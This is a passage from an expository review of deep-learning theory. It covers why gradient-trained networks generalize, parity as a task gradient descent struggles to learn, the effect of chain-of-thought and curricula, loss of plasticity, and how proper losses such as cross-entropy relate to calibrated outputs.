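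For networks with ordinary starting weights, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability of a given rule. Each extra bit also doubles the number of rules, so random networks produced rules of nearly every complexity about equally often. This balance is sensitive to how fast the probability falls. If it fell by a factor of only √2 per bit, rules of 40 bits would together be 1,024 times as common as rules of 20 bits.

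Mingard and colleagues upset this balance by using an S-shaped activation called tanh and making the random weights eight times larger. The simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average rule, but there were so many complex rules that together they were more likely. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 patterns until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the correct rule was simple, the networks with larger starting weights made many more mistakes. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. Larger starting weights also hurt performance on handwritten digits and photographs.

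This counts against the claim that gradient descent fits useful functions in any system it can train. Both kinds of network had the same layers and optimizer and reached zero training error, but one was much less useful. The fourth premise therefore needs a condition on the architecture and its starting weights.

Changing the starting weights also changes where gradient descent begins, so the optimizer could still cause the difference. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' rules without simulating training. They multiplied the share of random networks at each complexity by the chance that the best rules of that complexity would fit the examples. The predictions captured the main trends for both kinds of network. The researchers acknowledge that the optimizer may add useful biases, especially by learning features, and suspect that these biases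 matter for large language models.

### Finding good networks without gradients

If the preference lies in the architecture, random search should find good networks too. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments in which Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until the training loss was low. These networks did about as well on new data as those trained with gradients.

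Chiang and colleagues credited the loss landscape, but *Neural Redshift* (2024) offers a different explanation. The result held with squared error in place of cross-entropy, but disappeared with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. This suggests that the explanation lies in how parameters map to functions, and it is evidence against the idea that a probabilistic loss makes the solutions good.

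Other experiments found that random search gave poor results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting experiments used data sets of different sizes. They estimated how many parameter settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy in networks with two-valued weights. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

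*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorization, a simplified model in which a network is essentially a product of tables of numbers, random search generalizes worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Gradient descent therefore helps determine which function is chosen in at least some wide networks. The dispute continues, and *Deep lifts* (October 2026) is subtitled "Neural networks can generalize even with the dumbest optimizer".

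Random search would almost never find weights that give 10,000 correct labels, even in a network strongly biased toward the right kind of function. Gradient descent makes the search feasible, whichever side is right about why it finds functions that work on new data.

### Do older theorems already explain it?

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, but if the fitting procedure penalizes higher powers more heavily, it will fit a straight line when the points lie on a line. Wilson calls this a soft preference because it rules nothing out. Gaussian processes, a kind of kernel method that also gives probabilities, reproduce the results of the experiments with random labels, so the behaviour is not unique to neural networks.

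A theorem that is decades old covers such cases. Before seeing the data, give every candidate function h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to no more than one. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

error on new data ≤ error on n training examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The formula depends on the weight given to the fitted function, not on the number of candidates. If a function that can be stored in C bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᶜ, then functions that take fewer bits to store get stronger guarantees. For example, if a network makes no errors on 50,000 training examples and compresses to 8,000 bits, then with 95% confidence its error rate on new data is at most about 24%. A network that has memorized random labels gets no useful guarantee. Storing 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and at that size the formula's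 upper limit on the error rate is above 100%.

Bounds of this kind can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites one that puts the error of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6% on the photographs Zhang and colleagues used.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the theorem does not favour simple functions, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour complicated functions. How simple a function looks also depends on the language used to describe it. The formula sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, but its sign can match any yes-or-no labels on any number of suitably placed points. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good performance without an assumption about the data.

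This objection doesn't invalidate the guarantee, since anyone can compress a trained network and calculate the bound. But the bound can't explain why a network trained on photographs is compressible. That depends on regularities in the photographs and their labels, and on a training procedure that finds them. The theorem therefore complements explanations based on the optimizer and the architecture by showing why it matters which functions they make more likely.

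### Gradient descent as Bayesian sampling

The unit with 27 settings also shows how training could perform Bayesian inference without anyone intending it. The share of settings that compute each rule acts as a prior, the probability of that rule before any data. Discarding the settings that contradict the examples and rescaling the remaining shares to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each rule after seeing the data. Drawing settings at random until one fits the examples is the same as drawing a rule from this posterior.

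Researchers first looked for a similar process in the noise that small batches add to stochastic gradient descent. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) observes that with a constant step size, the parameters end up moving around a minimum, and that the right settings make their distribution approximate a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the match would be close if the noise were equally strong in every direction and stayed constant as the parameters moved.

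In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared learned functions instead of parameters. They trained a network with two wide hidden layers a million times, from different random starts, to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Each run used 10,000 examples and stopped as soon as the network made no training errors. They recorded each trained network's answers on the same 100 new images and treated that list of answers as the function it had learned.

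Random search would never find a network that fits 10,000 examples, so the posterior was estimated with a Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks. This estimate was close to the distribution of trained networks. Out of about 10³⁰ possible lists of answers to the test examples, a few tens accounted for 90% of the probability in each distribution, and they were largely the same lists. Among the trained networks, 97.7% gave a list that both methods found, as did 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Average error rates were 1.9% and 1.6%, respectively. Other optimizers, convolutional networks and a network that classified film reviews gave similar, though sometimes looser, matches.

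The comparison with 10³⁰ possibilities makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Any two methods that get about 98 of 100 images right will mostly produce lists with very few errors. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole list follows from the error rates on individual images. Much of the agreement therefore arises because both methods have higher error rates on the same images. The experiments used two categories, 50 or 100 test examples and mostly simple data, conditions far from those of current language models.

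### Cold posteriors

Mingard and colleagues mention a less favourable result from 2020. Wenzel and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate the posterior for networks of finite width, and the sampled networks predicted worse than networks trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved when the researchers lowered the posterior's temperature.

At temperature T, the sampler raises each posterior probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Setting T = 1 gives Bayes' rule. At T = ¼, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.996 and 0.004, as if the sampler had counted both the evidence and the prior four times. If such a "cold" posterior works better, then either Bayes' rule is the wrong ideal for these networks, or the prior or the description of the data is wrong.

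Two replies attribute the effect to how the data are described. Aitchison argued in 2021 that people who build benchmark data sets often keep an image only if several labellers agree on it. If three people independently called an image a cat, the label is worth three observations, but a standard posterior counts it as one. In the same year, Izmailov and colleagues sampled much more exhaustively with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found little need for a lower temperature. They traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds cropped or flipped copies of the training images and so makes it unclear how many separate observations there are.

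Wenzel's and Mingard's findings conflict less than they seem to. In their cross-entropy experiments, Mingard and colleagues compared trained networks with a posterior that excludes every function with a training error, which they describe as a low-temperature version of the usual posterior. Their results are therefore weak evidence that training follows the posterior at T = 1, but better evidence that it favours functions that many parameter settings compute. The second claim can be stated without Bayesian terms.

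### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes exactly the tradeoff in the posterior between accuracy and this kind of abundance. Standard statistics assumes that changing a parameter always changes the model's predictions, which is false for neural networks. In the 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan asked Murfet, a mathematician, what follows from dropping that assumption.

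The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings do almost equally well. If the loss near a solution looks like a sum of squares of k parameters, λ is k/2. With two parameters, x and y, that each range over an interval of length 1, a loss of x² + y² has a λ of 1, and the region where the loss is below 0.0001 has an area of about 0.0003. A loss of x² alone has a λ of 1/2, and the region where it is below 0.0001 has an area of 0.02, about 64 times as large.

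With n examples, the posterior gives the most weight to the solution with the lowest nL + λ ln n, where L is the loss and smaller terms are left out. If one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but a λ 5 lower, it gets more weight up to about 4,200 examples, and then the posterior switches to the more accurate one. Murfet and colleagues looked for similar jumps during the training of transformers with three million parameters, and found four or five stages that were mostly invisible in the loss curve.

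Murfet concedes that the theory does not rigorously connect how the posterior changes as data accumulate to how gradient descent progresses over training steps, and that it is unclear whether the stages matter in very large models. Critics also doubt that the extra mathematics helps explain generalization. Much of it concerns which of several parameter settings training will reach, which makes no difference to predictions on new data when those settings compute the same function.

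### Bayesian learning can still give incoherent answers

Even if gradient descent sampled perfectly from a posterior, the probabilities would describe which function training finds, without describing that function's outputs or giving its hidden units any meaning. In their experiments, Mingard and colleagues reduced each output to "yes" or "no" before comparing functions, so the outputs they compared weren't probabilities.

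The earlier example of rain and late trains shows how exact Bayesian sampling over parameters can return a function whose own probabilities are incoherent. Suppose two functions fit all the training examples and give the same chances as before for rain and for a late train in each kind of weather. For the overall chance of a late train, one gives 0.5 and the other gives 0.32, the only coherent answer. If no training example bears on this overall chance, and nine times as many parameter settings compute the incoherent function, then exact Bayesian sampling will return that function 90% of the time. Averaging the two functions according to their posterior probabilities gives 0.48, which is still incoherent.

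## What can gradient descent not learn?

Networks with ordinary starting weights favour simple functions, but they fail to learn some rules that take one sentence to state. The classic example is parity. Each input is a row of n bits, and the answer depends on a fixed, secret subset of the positions. The answer is "odd" if the bits in those positions have an odd sum and "even" otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their answers and has to predict the answers for new inputs.

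A small network can compute any rule of this kind. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU with its own threshold to the sum of the chosen bits. The output unit combines the results into a zigzag that alternates between the two answers as the sum rises. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) note in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that about 3n/2 hidden units are enough.

Gaussian elimination also finds the subset quickly, using only slightly more than n examples and about n³ operations. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. If the input 110 is labeled odd, then s₁ + s₂ is odd. If 011 is labeled odd and 111 is labeled even, then s₂ + s₃ is odd and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. The first and last of these facts give s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1.

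Gradient descent does much worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with 10n hidden units, far more than necessary, using a margin loss. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing.

### A gradient that hardly depends on the answer

Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. A learner that correctly identifies whether the rule uses each of 30 positions, except for one, therefore still predicts no better than a coin flip, and its loss is no lower than if it had guessed at random.

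The same fact determines the gradient. Write the correct answer as h(x) = 1 for even and −1 for odd, let f(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be the slope of that output with respect to one weight. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope of the average loss is

average of f(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x).

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. Because the 2ⁿ parity rules are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of that term sum to the average of g(x)² over all the rules. Averaged over the rules, the squared term is therefore that sum divided by 2ⁿ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved more generally that the variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G bounds the size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights.

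At n = 30, 1/2ⁿ is about 10⁻⁹. Estimating a slope from b random examples adds an error whose variance is roughly the average of g(x)² divided by b, so the signal is visible only when b reaches about a billion. At n = 60, the typical signal is about a billionth of the size of the slopes, which is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Changing the architecture doesn't help, because the bound holds for any differentiable network.

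A network trained on a fixed set of examples can fit them without learning the rule behind the labels. In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Abbe and Sandon describe an experiment with pictures of a 13-by-13 grid whose squares are randomly black or white, labeled by whether the number of black squares is odd. A network with three hidden layers learned to fit 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. That many examples is enough for Gaussian elimination to find the rule, since there are only 169 unknowns. The network failed even though it was trained with cross-entropy, a probabilistic loss.

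A loss surface without bad local minima doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will succeed either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers the parity of all n bits in a model built as a tree of small tables of numbers. The model has no spurious local minima of the kind the paper analyses, so a downhill path always exists. But from one half-learned state, small moves along any downhill path lower the loss at most in proportion to the distance raised to the power n/2. For n = 30, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 10⁻¹⁵.

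### Cross-predictability

Parity is an extreme case of a property that can be measured for any collection of possible targets. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, call it cross-predictability. Draw two targets F and F′ independently from the collection, with answers written as 1 and −1. Average their product over the inputs, square the result, and average again over the choice of targets:

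CP = E_{F,F′}[(E_x F(x)F′(x))²].

If every draw gives the same function, CP is 1. For parity, the inner average is 1 when the two subsets are the same and 0 otherwise, so CP is 2⁻ⁿ. If the subset is known to contain exactly k positions, CP is one divided by the number of such subsets. With 30 bits, that is 1/4,060 for k = 3 and about 1/155 million for k = 15.

Their failure theorem covers gradient descent that averages over m fresh examples at each step and adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. Whatever the network, starting weights or differentiable loss, its accuracy on new inputs is at most

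½ + (J/σ)(1/m + CP)^¼.

J is the "junk flow", the total length of the gradient steps the network would take if the labels were coin flips. If J/σ is 1,000 and n is 100, then with unlimited examples per step, the accuracy on parity is at most 50.003%. Abbe and Sandon proved that when n is large enough, the failure on parity persists with up to 2^(n/10) steps and noise variance as small as 2^(−n/10).

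The bound has little bearing on ordinary training runs. With J/σ still at 1,000, m would have to be about 10¹⁶ for the batch-size term alone to allow an accuracy limit of 60%. The theorem also covers only what gradient descent can find from labelled examples, so it doesn't rule out a trained language model solving parity by writing a Gaussian elimination program.

These theorems concern a randomly chosen subset of the bits, whereas in practice the subset is fixed. A designer who knows the subset can encode the answer in the starting weights. Random starting weights don't favour any position over another, so failure on random subsets of a given size implies failure on a typical fixed one. That argument doesn't explain why the parity of all the bits is hard, since only one subset has that size. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that,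 for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, slightly perturbed gradient descent fails on any fixed parity above a minimum size, including the parity of all the bits.

### Networks that can learn whatever is learnable

In the same 2020 paper, Abbe and Sandon also proved a seemingly opposite result. For any algorithm that learns from examples in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n), there is a polynomial-size network that stochastic gradient descent trains to essentially the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The network's starting weights are specially chosen but don't depend on the target. The result covers parity.

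The network is in effect a computer that runs the learning algorithm. Some of its weights act as memory, and the gradient steps write to them. To learn parity, the network can store what it needs from each example and carry out Gaussian elimination. The two theorems are compatible because their conditions differ.

| | Failure theorem | Universality theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Any | Built to emulate a learning algorithm |
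| Examples per step | Many, averaged together | One |
| Noise in the weights | At least a minimum amount | None, or a limited amount |

Averaging matters because a step based on one example can record that example's details, whereas an average over many examples mixes their details together. A learner that receives only approximate averages is called a statistical-query learner. Researchers have known since the 1990s that such learners can't learn parity efficiently. To learn the parity of k out of n positions, they need on the order of nᵏ queries, as *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) recounts.

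*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that what gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size and how precisely the computer stores the gradient. Let b be the batch size and ρ the rounding unit, with each component of the gradient limited to between −1 and 1. If bρ is below 1/8, a single example can still affect the rounded average, and training a suitably built network can emulate any learning algorithm. If b is much larger than ln(n)/ρ², training is no more powerful than learning from statistical queries. When ρ is about 0.001, the first case covers batches smaller than about 125, and the second covers batches well above a few million for n = 30. Even gradient descent on the full data set can emulate any learning algorithm if the arithmetic is precise enough.

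Gradient descent is completely general in the same sense that a programmable computer is. The designer puts the learning algorithm into the starting weights, and gradient descent only executes it. Practical networks start from random weights, and the theorem gives no reason to expect those weights to contain an elimination program.

### When training stops at straight lines

Gradient descent can also fail on targets that, unlike parity, are easy to approach gradually. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (Holzmüller and Steinwart, 2020) proves that a common way of training networks does not guarantee that the error approaches the lowest achievable level as examples accumulate, a guarantee that support vector machines have.

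The networks have one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, with biases that start at zero, as is the default in TensorFlow and Keras. The output is a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. With zero biases, every kink starts at the input 0. To fit a curve on either side of 0, training has to move some kinks outwards, past the data points.

One of their examples has only six points:

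| Input | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A network with six hidden units can fit these points perfectly. But while its kinks stay between −1 and 1, the network is a straight line on each side, and the best-fitting line on each side is zero everywhere. With that fit, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. On the right, for instance, the errors are −1, 2 and −1. They sum to zero both before and after each is multiplied by its input, so gradient descent leaves every weight and bias unchanged.

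Training could avoid this trap by moving the kinks before it reaches the best lines. In wide networks it usually doesn't, because the many output weights together adjust the lines much faster than the biases move the kinks. In simulations with 10,000 runs per setting, the probability that any kink passed a data point fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the network's width. Small random batches gave similar results when training stopped early.

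The result holds only when the data leave a gap around zero and the best line on each side passes through or very near the origin. Random starting biases would spread the kinks out, and the convergence proofs for very wide networks exclude this case by assuming that no two inputs are multiples of each other. Holzmüller and Steinwart extended the proof to higher-dimensional inputs only when the data lie on a line, although they saw similar failures on one two-dimensional data set. Whether deep networks fail in the same way is an open question. The proof is strong evidence that starting weights matter, but it gives little reason to think that large image or language models get stuck in this way.

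*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Hannibal, Jentzen and Do, 2024) proves that, as ReLU networks of any depth grow, the probability that training reaches the lowest possible loss tends to zero. This holds for plain stochastic gradient descent, Adam and several other optimizers.

Dead units can keep gradient descent from reaching the minimum loss. A ReLU unit is dead if it is off for every input, and because its gradient is then zero, training never changes its weights. A unit with one input between 0 and 1, and a weight and bias drawn independently from the same normal distribution centered at zero, is dead with probability 3/8. The probability that none of 100 such units is dead is about 4 × 10⁻²¹. A network with enough dead units could always lower its loss by using them, so it can't be at the minimum.

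The proof assumes that the lowest possible loss stays above zero, which excludes networks large enough to fit their training data exactly. This assumption may suit language models better, since they train on more text than they can fit, but the proof uses squared error and fully connected layers rather than transformers. With hundreds of inputs, a random unit is also much less likely to be off everywhere, so the limit may apply only to extremely large networks. Hannibal and colleagues stress that training may still succeed by reaching a loss close to the minimum. Since useful networks need only a low loss, this theorem does little to weaken the case for gradient descent.

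### Adding the missing steps

Parity becomes easy when training includes intermediate results. For a hidden subset of eight positions, these can be the products of pairs of bits (written as 1 and −1), then the products of pairs of those results, and so on. Each product in the first step is a parity of two of the n positions. At n = 30 there are only 435 possible pairs, so the variance of the gradient across possible targets is about 1/435 of its maximum instead of a billionth.

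*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the whole rule in a single gradient update if the loss includes every intermediate product and training supplies the correct earlier ones. But labeling these products requires already knowing the subset, which Gaussian elimination can find without the labels.

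When the task is to compute the parity of all the bits, the intermediate steps are just running totals, so they contain no hidden information about the task. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained to write out these steps were 100% accurate at every length from 8 to 256 bits. Transformers trained only on final answers reached 66% at 8 bits and 50% at longer lengths. When models wrote no steps but had the running totals as extra training targets, 15 of 18 runs succeeded. The answer-only models therefore failed because of their training signal, not because the network couldn't compute parity.

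In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can learn a hidden parity from worked steps, then learn to answer directly as training removes the steps one at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar theorem for deeper transformers. In these cases, good weights for answering directly exist, and gradient descent can reach them by training with the steps first. However, in experiments on related counting tasks, accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as the models internalized more of the steps.

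A curriculum can create partial progress without revealing any steps. Suppose the subset has ten positions, each bit is 1 with probability 5% instead of 50%, and the answer is 1 for even and −1 for odd. When one of the ten bits is 0, the average answer is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, and when it is 1, the average is −0.39. Each relevant bit is therefore correlated with the answer, whereas with evenly balanced bits both averages are zero. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) cites a proof that starting with such sparse inputs reduces the time and the number of examples a two-layer network needs.

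Worked steps can help even when they are rare in the data. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers on 50-bit parity and included running totals in only a quarter of the examples. After about ten million examples, the models still guessed when they always chose the most probable next token. When they sampled tokens instead, they wrote correct worked solutions a quarter of the time, matching the training data, and guessed otherwise.

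The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and accuracy quickly rose to 100%. Worked solutions are always right and guesses are right half the time, so keeping only the correct responses raises the share of worked solutions from 25% to 40% in one round. In both the experiments and a simplified theoretical model, choosing the most probable token succeeds once that share passes about a third. The method still works only if the data contains some correct demonstrations.

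### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also learn a task early in training and fail to learn an equally hard one later. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks that each involved telling two classes apart, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task their accuracy was close to or below a linear model's. Even in a constant environment, a simulated walking robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed.

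In the robot's network, most units had become nearly inactive and the weights had kept growing. Penalizing large weights helped, as did continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of little-used units to random values throughout training. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone isn't enough for learning that continues indefinitely, and that it needs a random component.

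So far the effect looks much milder in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens each time. Periodically they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which the model had not seen, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Earlier training helped at first in the larger models, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The changes were typically on the order of a percent.

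Larger models lasted longer, but doubling the number of parameters multiplied the number of training tokens before the decline by only about 1.8. If this trend continued, the decline would begin at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, though both models are far larger than those tested. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause. Inactive units, growing weights and unhelpful attention patterns all appeared, but none consistently tracked the decline.

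### What "general" can mean

Gradient descent can learn any target it can approach through gradual improvement. At the starting weights, some small change must improve the fit enough to be detectable above the noise with a practical number of examples. The same must hold after each improvement until the error is low.

Ordinary images seem to offer such a path. Abbe and Sandon point out that the objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly related to that pixel's colour, which gives training a starting point. Low cross-predictability can rule out such a starting point for a whole collection of targets, but high cross-predictability doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. For example, a collection that contains only one function has the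 highest possible cross-predictability, even if no practical network can compute that function.

Whether gradient descent can reach a target through small steps that reduce the loss depends on the target, the data, the architecture and the current weights. Designers can create such a path by adding intermediate targets to the loss, but making the loss probabilistic is not enough. A network trained with cross-entropy to predict parity can at first do no better than assign "odd" a probability of 50% for every input. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they leave almost no gradient to follow.

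## When do trained outputs turn out to be probabilities?

A network that answers 50% to every parity question is well calibrated, although nobody built probabilities into it. The main rival to the view that meaning is dispensable starts from facts like this and holds that the loss gives the outputs their meaning. Cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest when the output equals the true probability, so lowering them pushes the output toward that probability, whatever the network looks like inside.

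### Why 0.7 is the best answer

Suppose that 70% of the cases with a certain input have the label "yes". The network has to give all of them the same output, q. The average cross-entropy on these cases is

C(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

and its slope is

−0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q) = (q − 0.7) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at 0.7. The average squared error, 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², simplifies to (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, so it is also lowest at 0.7. But the average absolute error, 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, simplifies to 0.7 − 0.4q, so it keeps falling until the output reaches 1.

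| Output | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Cross-entropy and squared error (called the Brier score when applied to probabilities) are proper, but absolute error is not.

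Every label in this example is 0 or 1, and the output settles at 0.7 because the gradients balance there. Each "yes" pushes the logit up with a gradient of size 0.3 and each "no" pushes it down with one of size 0.7, but there are seven "yes" cases for every three "no" cases, so the two sides cancel. The same holds for the tens of thousands of possible next tokens in a language model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that minimizing cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data's distribution and the model's, which promotes calibration if the training data represent the task.

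### Likelihood in place of error

Early users of backpropagation minimized squared error without giving the outputs a probabilistic meaning. Baum and Wilczek (1988), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, a paper for a 1987 conference, proposed treating the outputs as probabilities and maximizing likelihood instead. Their example was medical diagnosis. The inputs are symptoms, each output is the probability of one disease, and training makes the diagnoses in a set of past cases as likely as possible. For an output f and a target t, the quantity to maximize is

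t ln f + (1 − t) ln(1 − f).

The target can be a probability when the diagnosis was uncertain. Computing the new gradient by backpropagation takes about the same amount of computation.

Baum and Wilczek expected likelihood to give more accurate predictions than squared error because its slope is steeper. If the target is 1 and the output is already 0.99, the slope with respect to the output is 0.02 for squared error and 1.01 for log-likelihood. With squared error, the network learns little more from this example. Because outputs never quite reached 0 or 1, researchers had started replacing targets of 0 and 1 with numbers such as 0.2 and 0.8.

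The difference matters more when the network is confidently wrong. If a logistic output unit gives 0.01 and the target is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's weighted sum is about 0.02 for squared error and 0.99 for cross-entropy, so cross-entropy corrects the mistake about fifty times as fast. This advantage of the probabilistic loss comes from the shape of its curve and would remain if nobody thought of the output as a probability.

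### Small networks that weigh evidence

In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2017), small networks, most with 200 hidden units, learned nine tasks that psychologists use to study perception. In one task, the network receives two noisy signals of the same quantity, and their reliability varies from trial to trial. The best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable signal. After each trial, training supplied only the correct answer, with no probabilities.

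The networks came close to the best possible performance. One network trained on only 50 examples of this task, all with two equally strong signals. Orhan and Ma then tested it with one signal up to five times as strong as the other. The network relied more on the stronger signal, and its typical error was 10.9% above the optimum.

They also checked whether a network that outputs only a best estimate still represents how uncertain that estimate is. They froze its hidden layer and connected it to a larger network that had to combine the first network's two input signals with a third. Doing this well requires information about how reliable the first two signals are, and the larger network lost little accuracy.

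Orhan and Ma call the feedback non-probabilistic in their paper's title, but the losses were squared error and cross-entropy, which are both proper, so the rival view predicts the outputs. They also found that the uncertainty can be recovered from the hidden layer. This result goes further, because the loss didn't require the network to keep that information. But they note that even a few random combinations of the inputs would preserve much of the information in them. Being able to recover the uncertainty from the hidden layer is also a much weaker property than each hidden unit standing for a random variable.

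### When minimizing a proper loss is not enough

The calculation with 0.7 assumed that the output for one input can change freely, but a real network uses the same parameters for every input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) discusses a similar guarantee and lists limited data, imperfect optimization, limited model capacity and a shift between training and test data as reasons calibration can fail in practice.

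A model with limited capacity can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for logistic regression with a single input, x. Half the cases are "no", with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only produce an S-shaped curve, and the one with the lowest cross-entropy is about σ(1.45x). At x = 0.76 it gives 0.75, although only half of such cases are "yes". A constant output of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy is higher, so minimizing the loss does not produce it.

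Błasiok and colleagues also show that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule that replaces its outputs with other numbers lowers a strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability. In the example, replacing 0.75 with 0.5 lowers the average loss on those cases from 0.84 to 0.69. Closing any other gap between stated probability and observed frequency would also lower the loss. If there is no gap, every replacement moves an output away from the observed frequency and raises the loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a measure called the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01 if no sufficiently smooth correction lowers the squared error by more than 0.0001.

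Passing this test is much easier than finding the true probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day passes if it rains on 30% of days. A deep network should also pass more easily than logistic regression, because a few extra layers can compute a correction to the outputs. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that a well-trained network already includes such easy improvements. But calibration on new data requires a low loss on new data, and training directly lowers only the loss on the training examples.

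### Image classifiers lost calibration and regained it

The gap between training and test loss probably explains why the calibration of image classifiers got worse before it got better. Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that a five-layer network trained with cross-entropy loss was well calibrated on photographs in 100 categories. A 110-layer network trained with the same loss was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

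Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, was often the best way to correct a network's probabilities. The user chooses the constant on separate data. Halving the logits in the first softmax example lowers the top probability from 0.665 to 0.506 without changing the order of the classes. When such a simple correction helps this much, the network fails the test of Błasiok and colleagues by a wide margin.

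Błasiok and colleagues cite *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) as evidence that newer image models can be well calibrated without correction, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the 2017 finding was never a general rule. Błasiok and colleagues point to the amount of data as the reason for the difference. The older classifiers trained on small data sets until they fit every example. After that, raising their confidence kept lowering the training loss even if it raised the loss on new images. With a massive data set, the two losses are nearly the same, so overconfidence raises the training loss about as much as it raises the loss on new images.

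### Language models before and after post-training

Pretraining a language model meets these conditions unusually well. The model learns to predict the next token with a cross-entropy loss, and many models train on most of their text only once.

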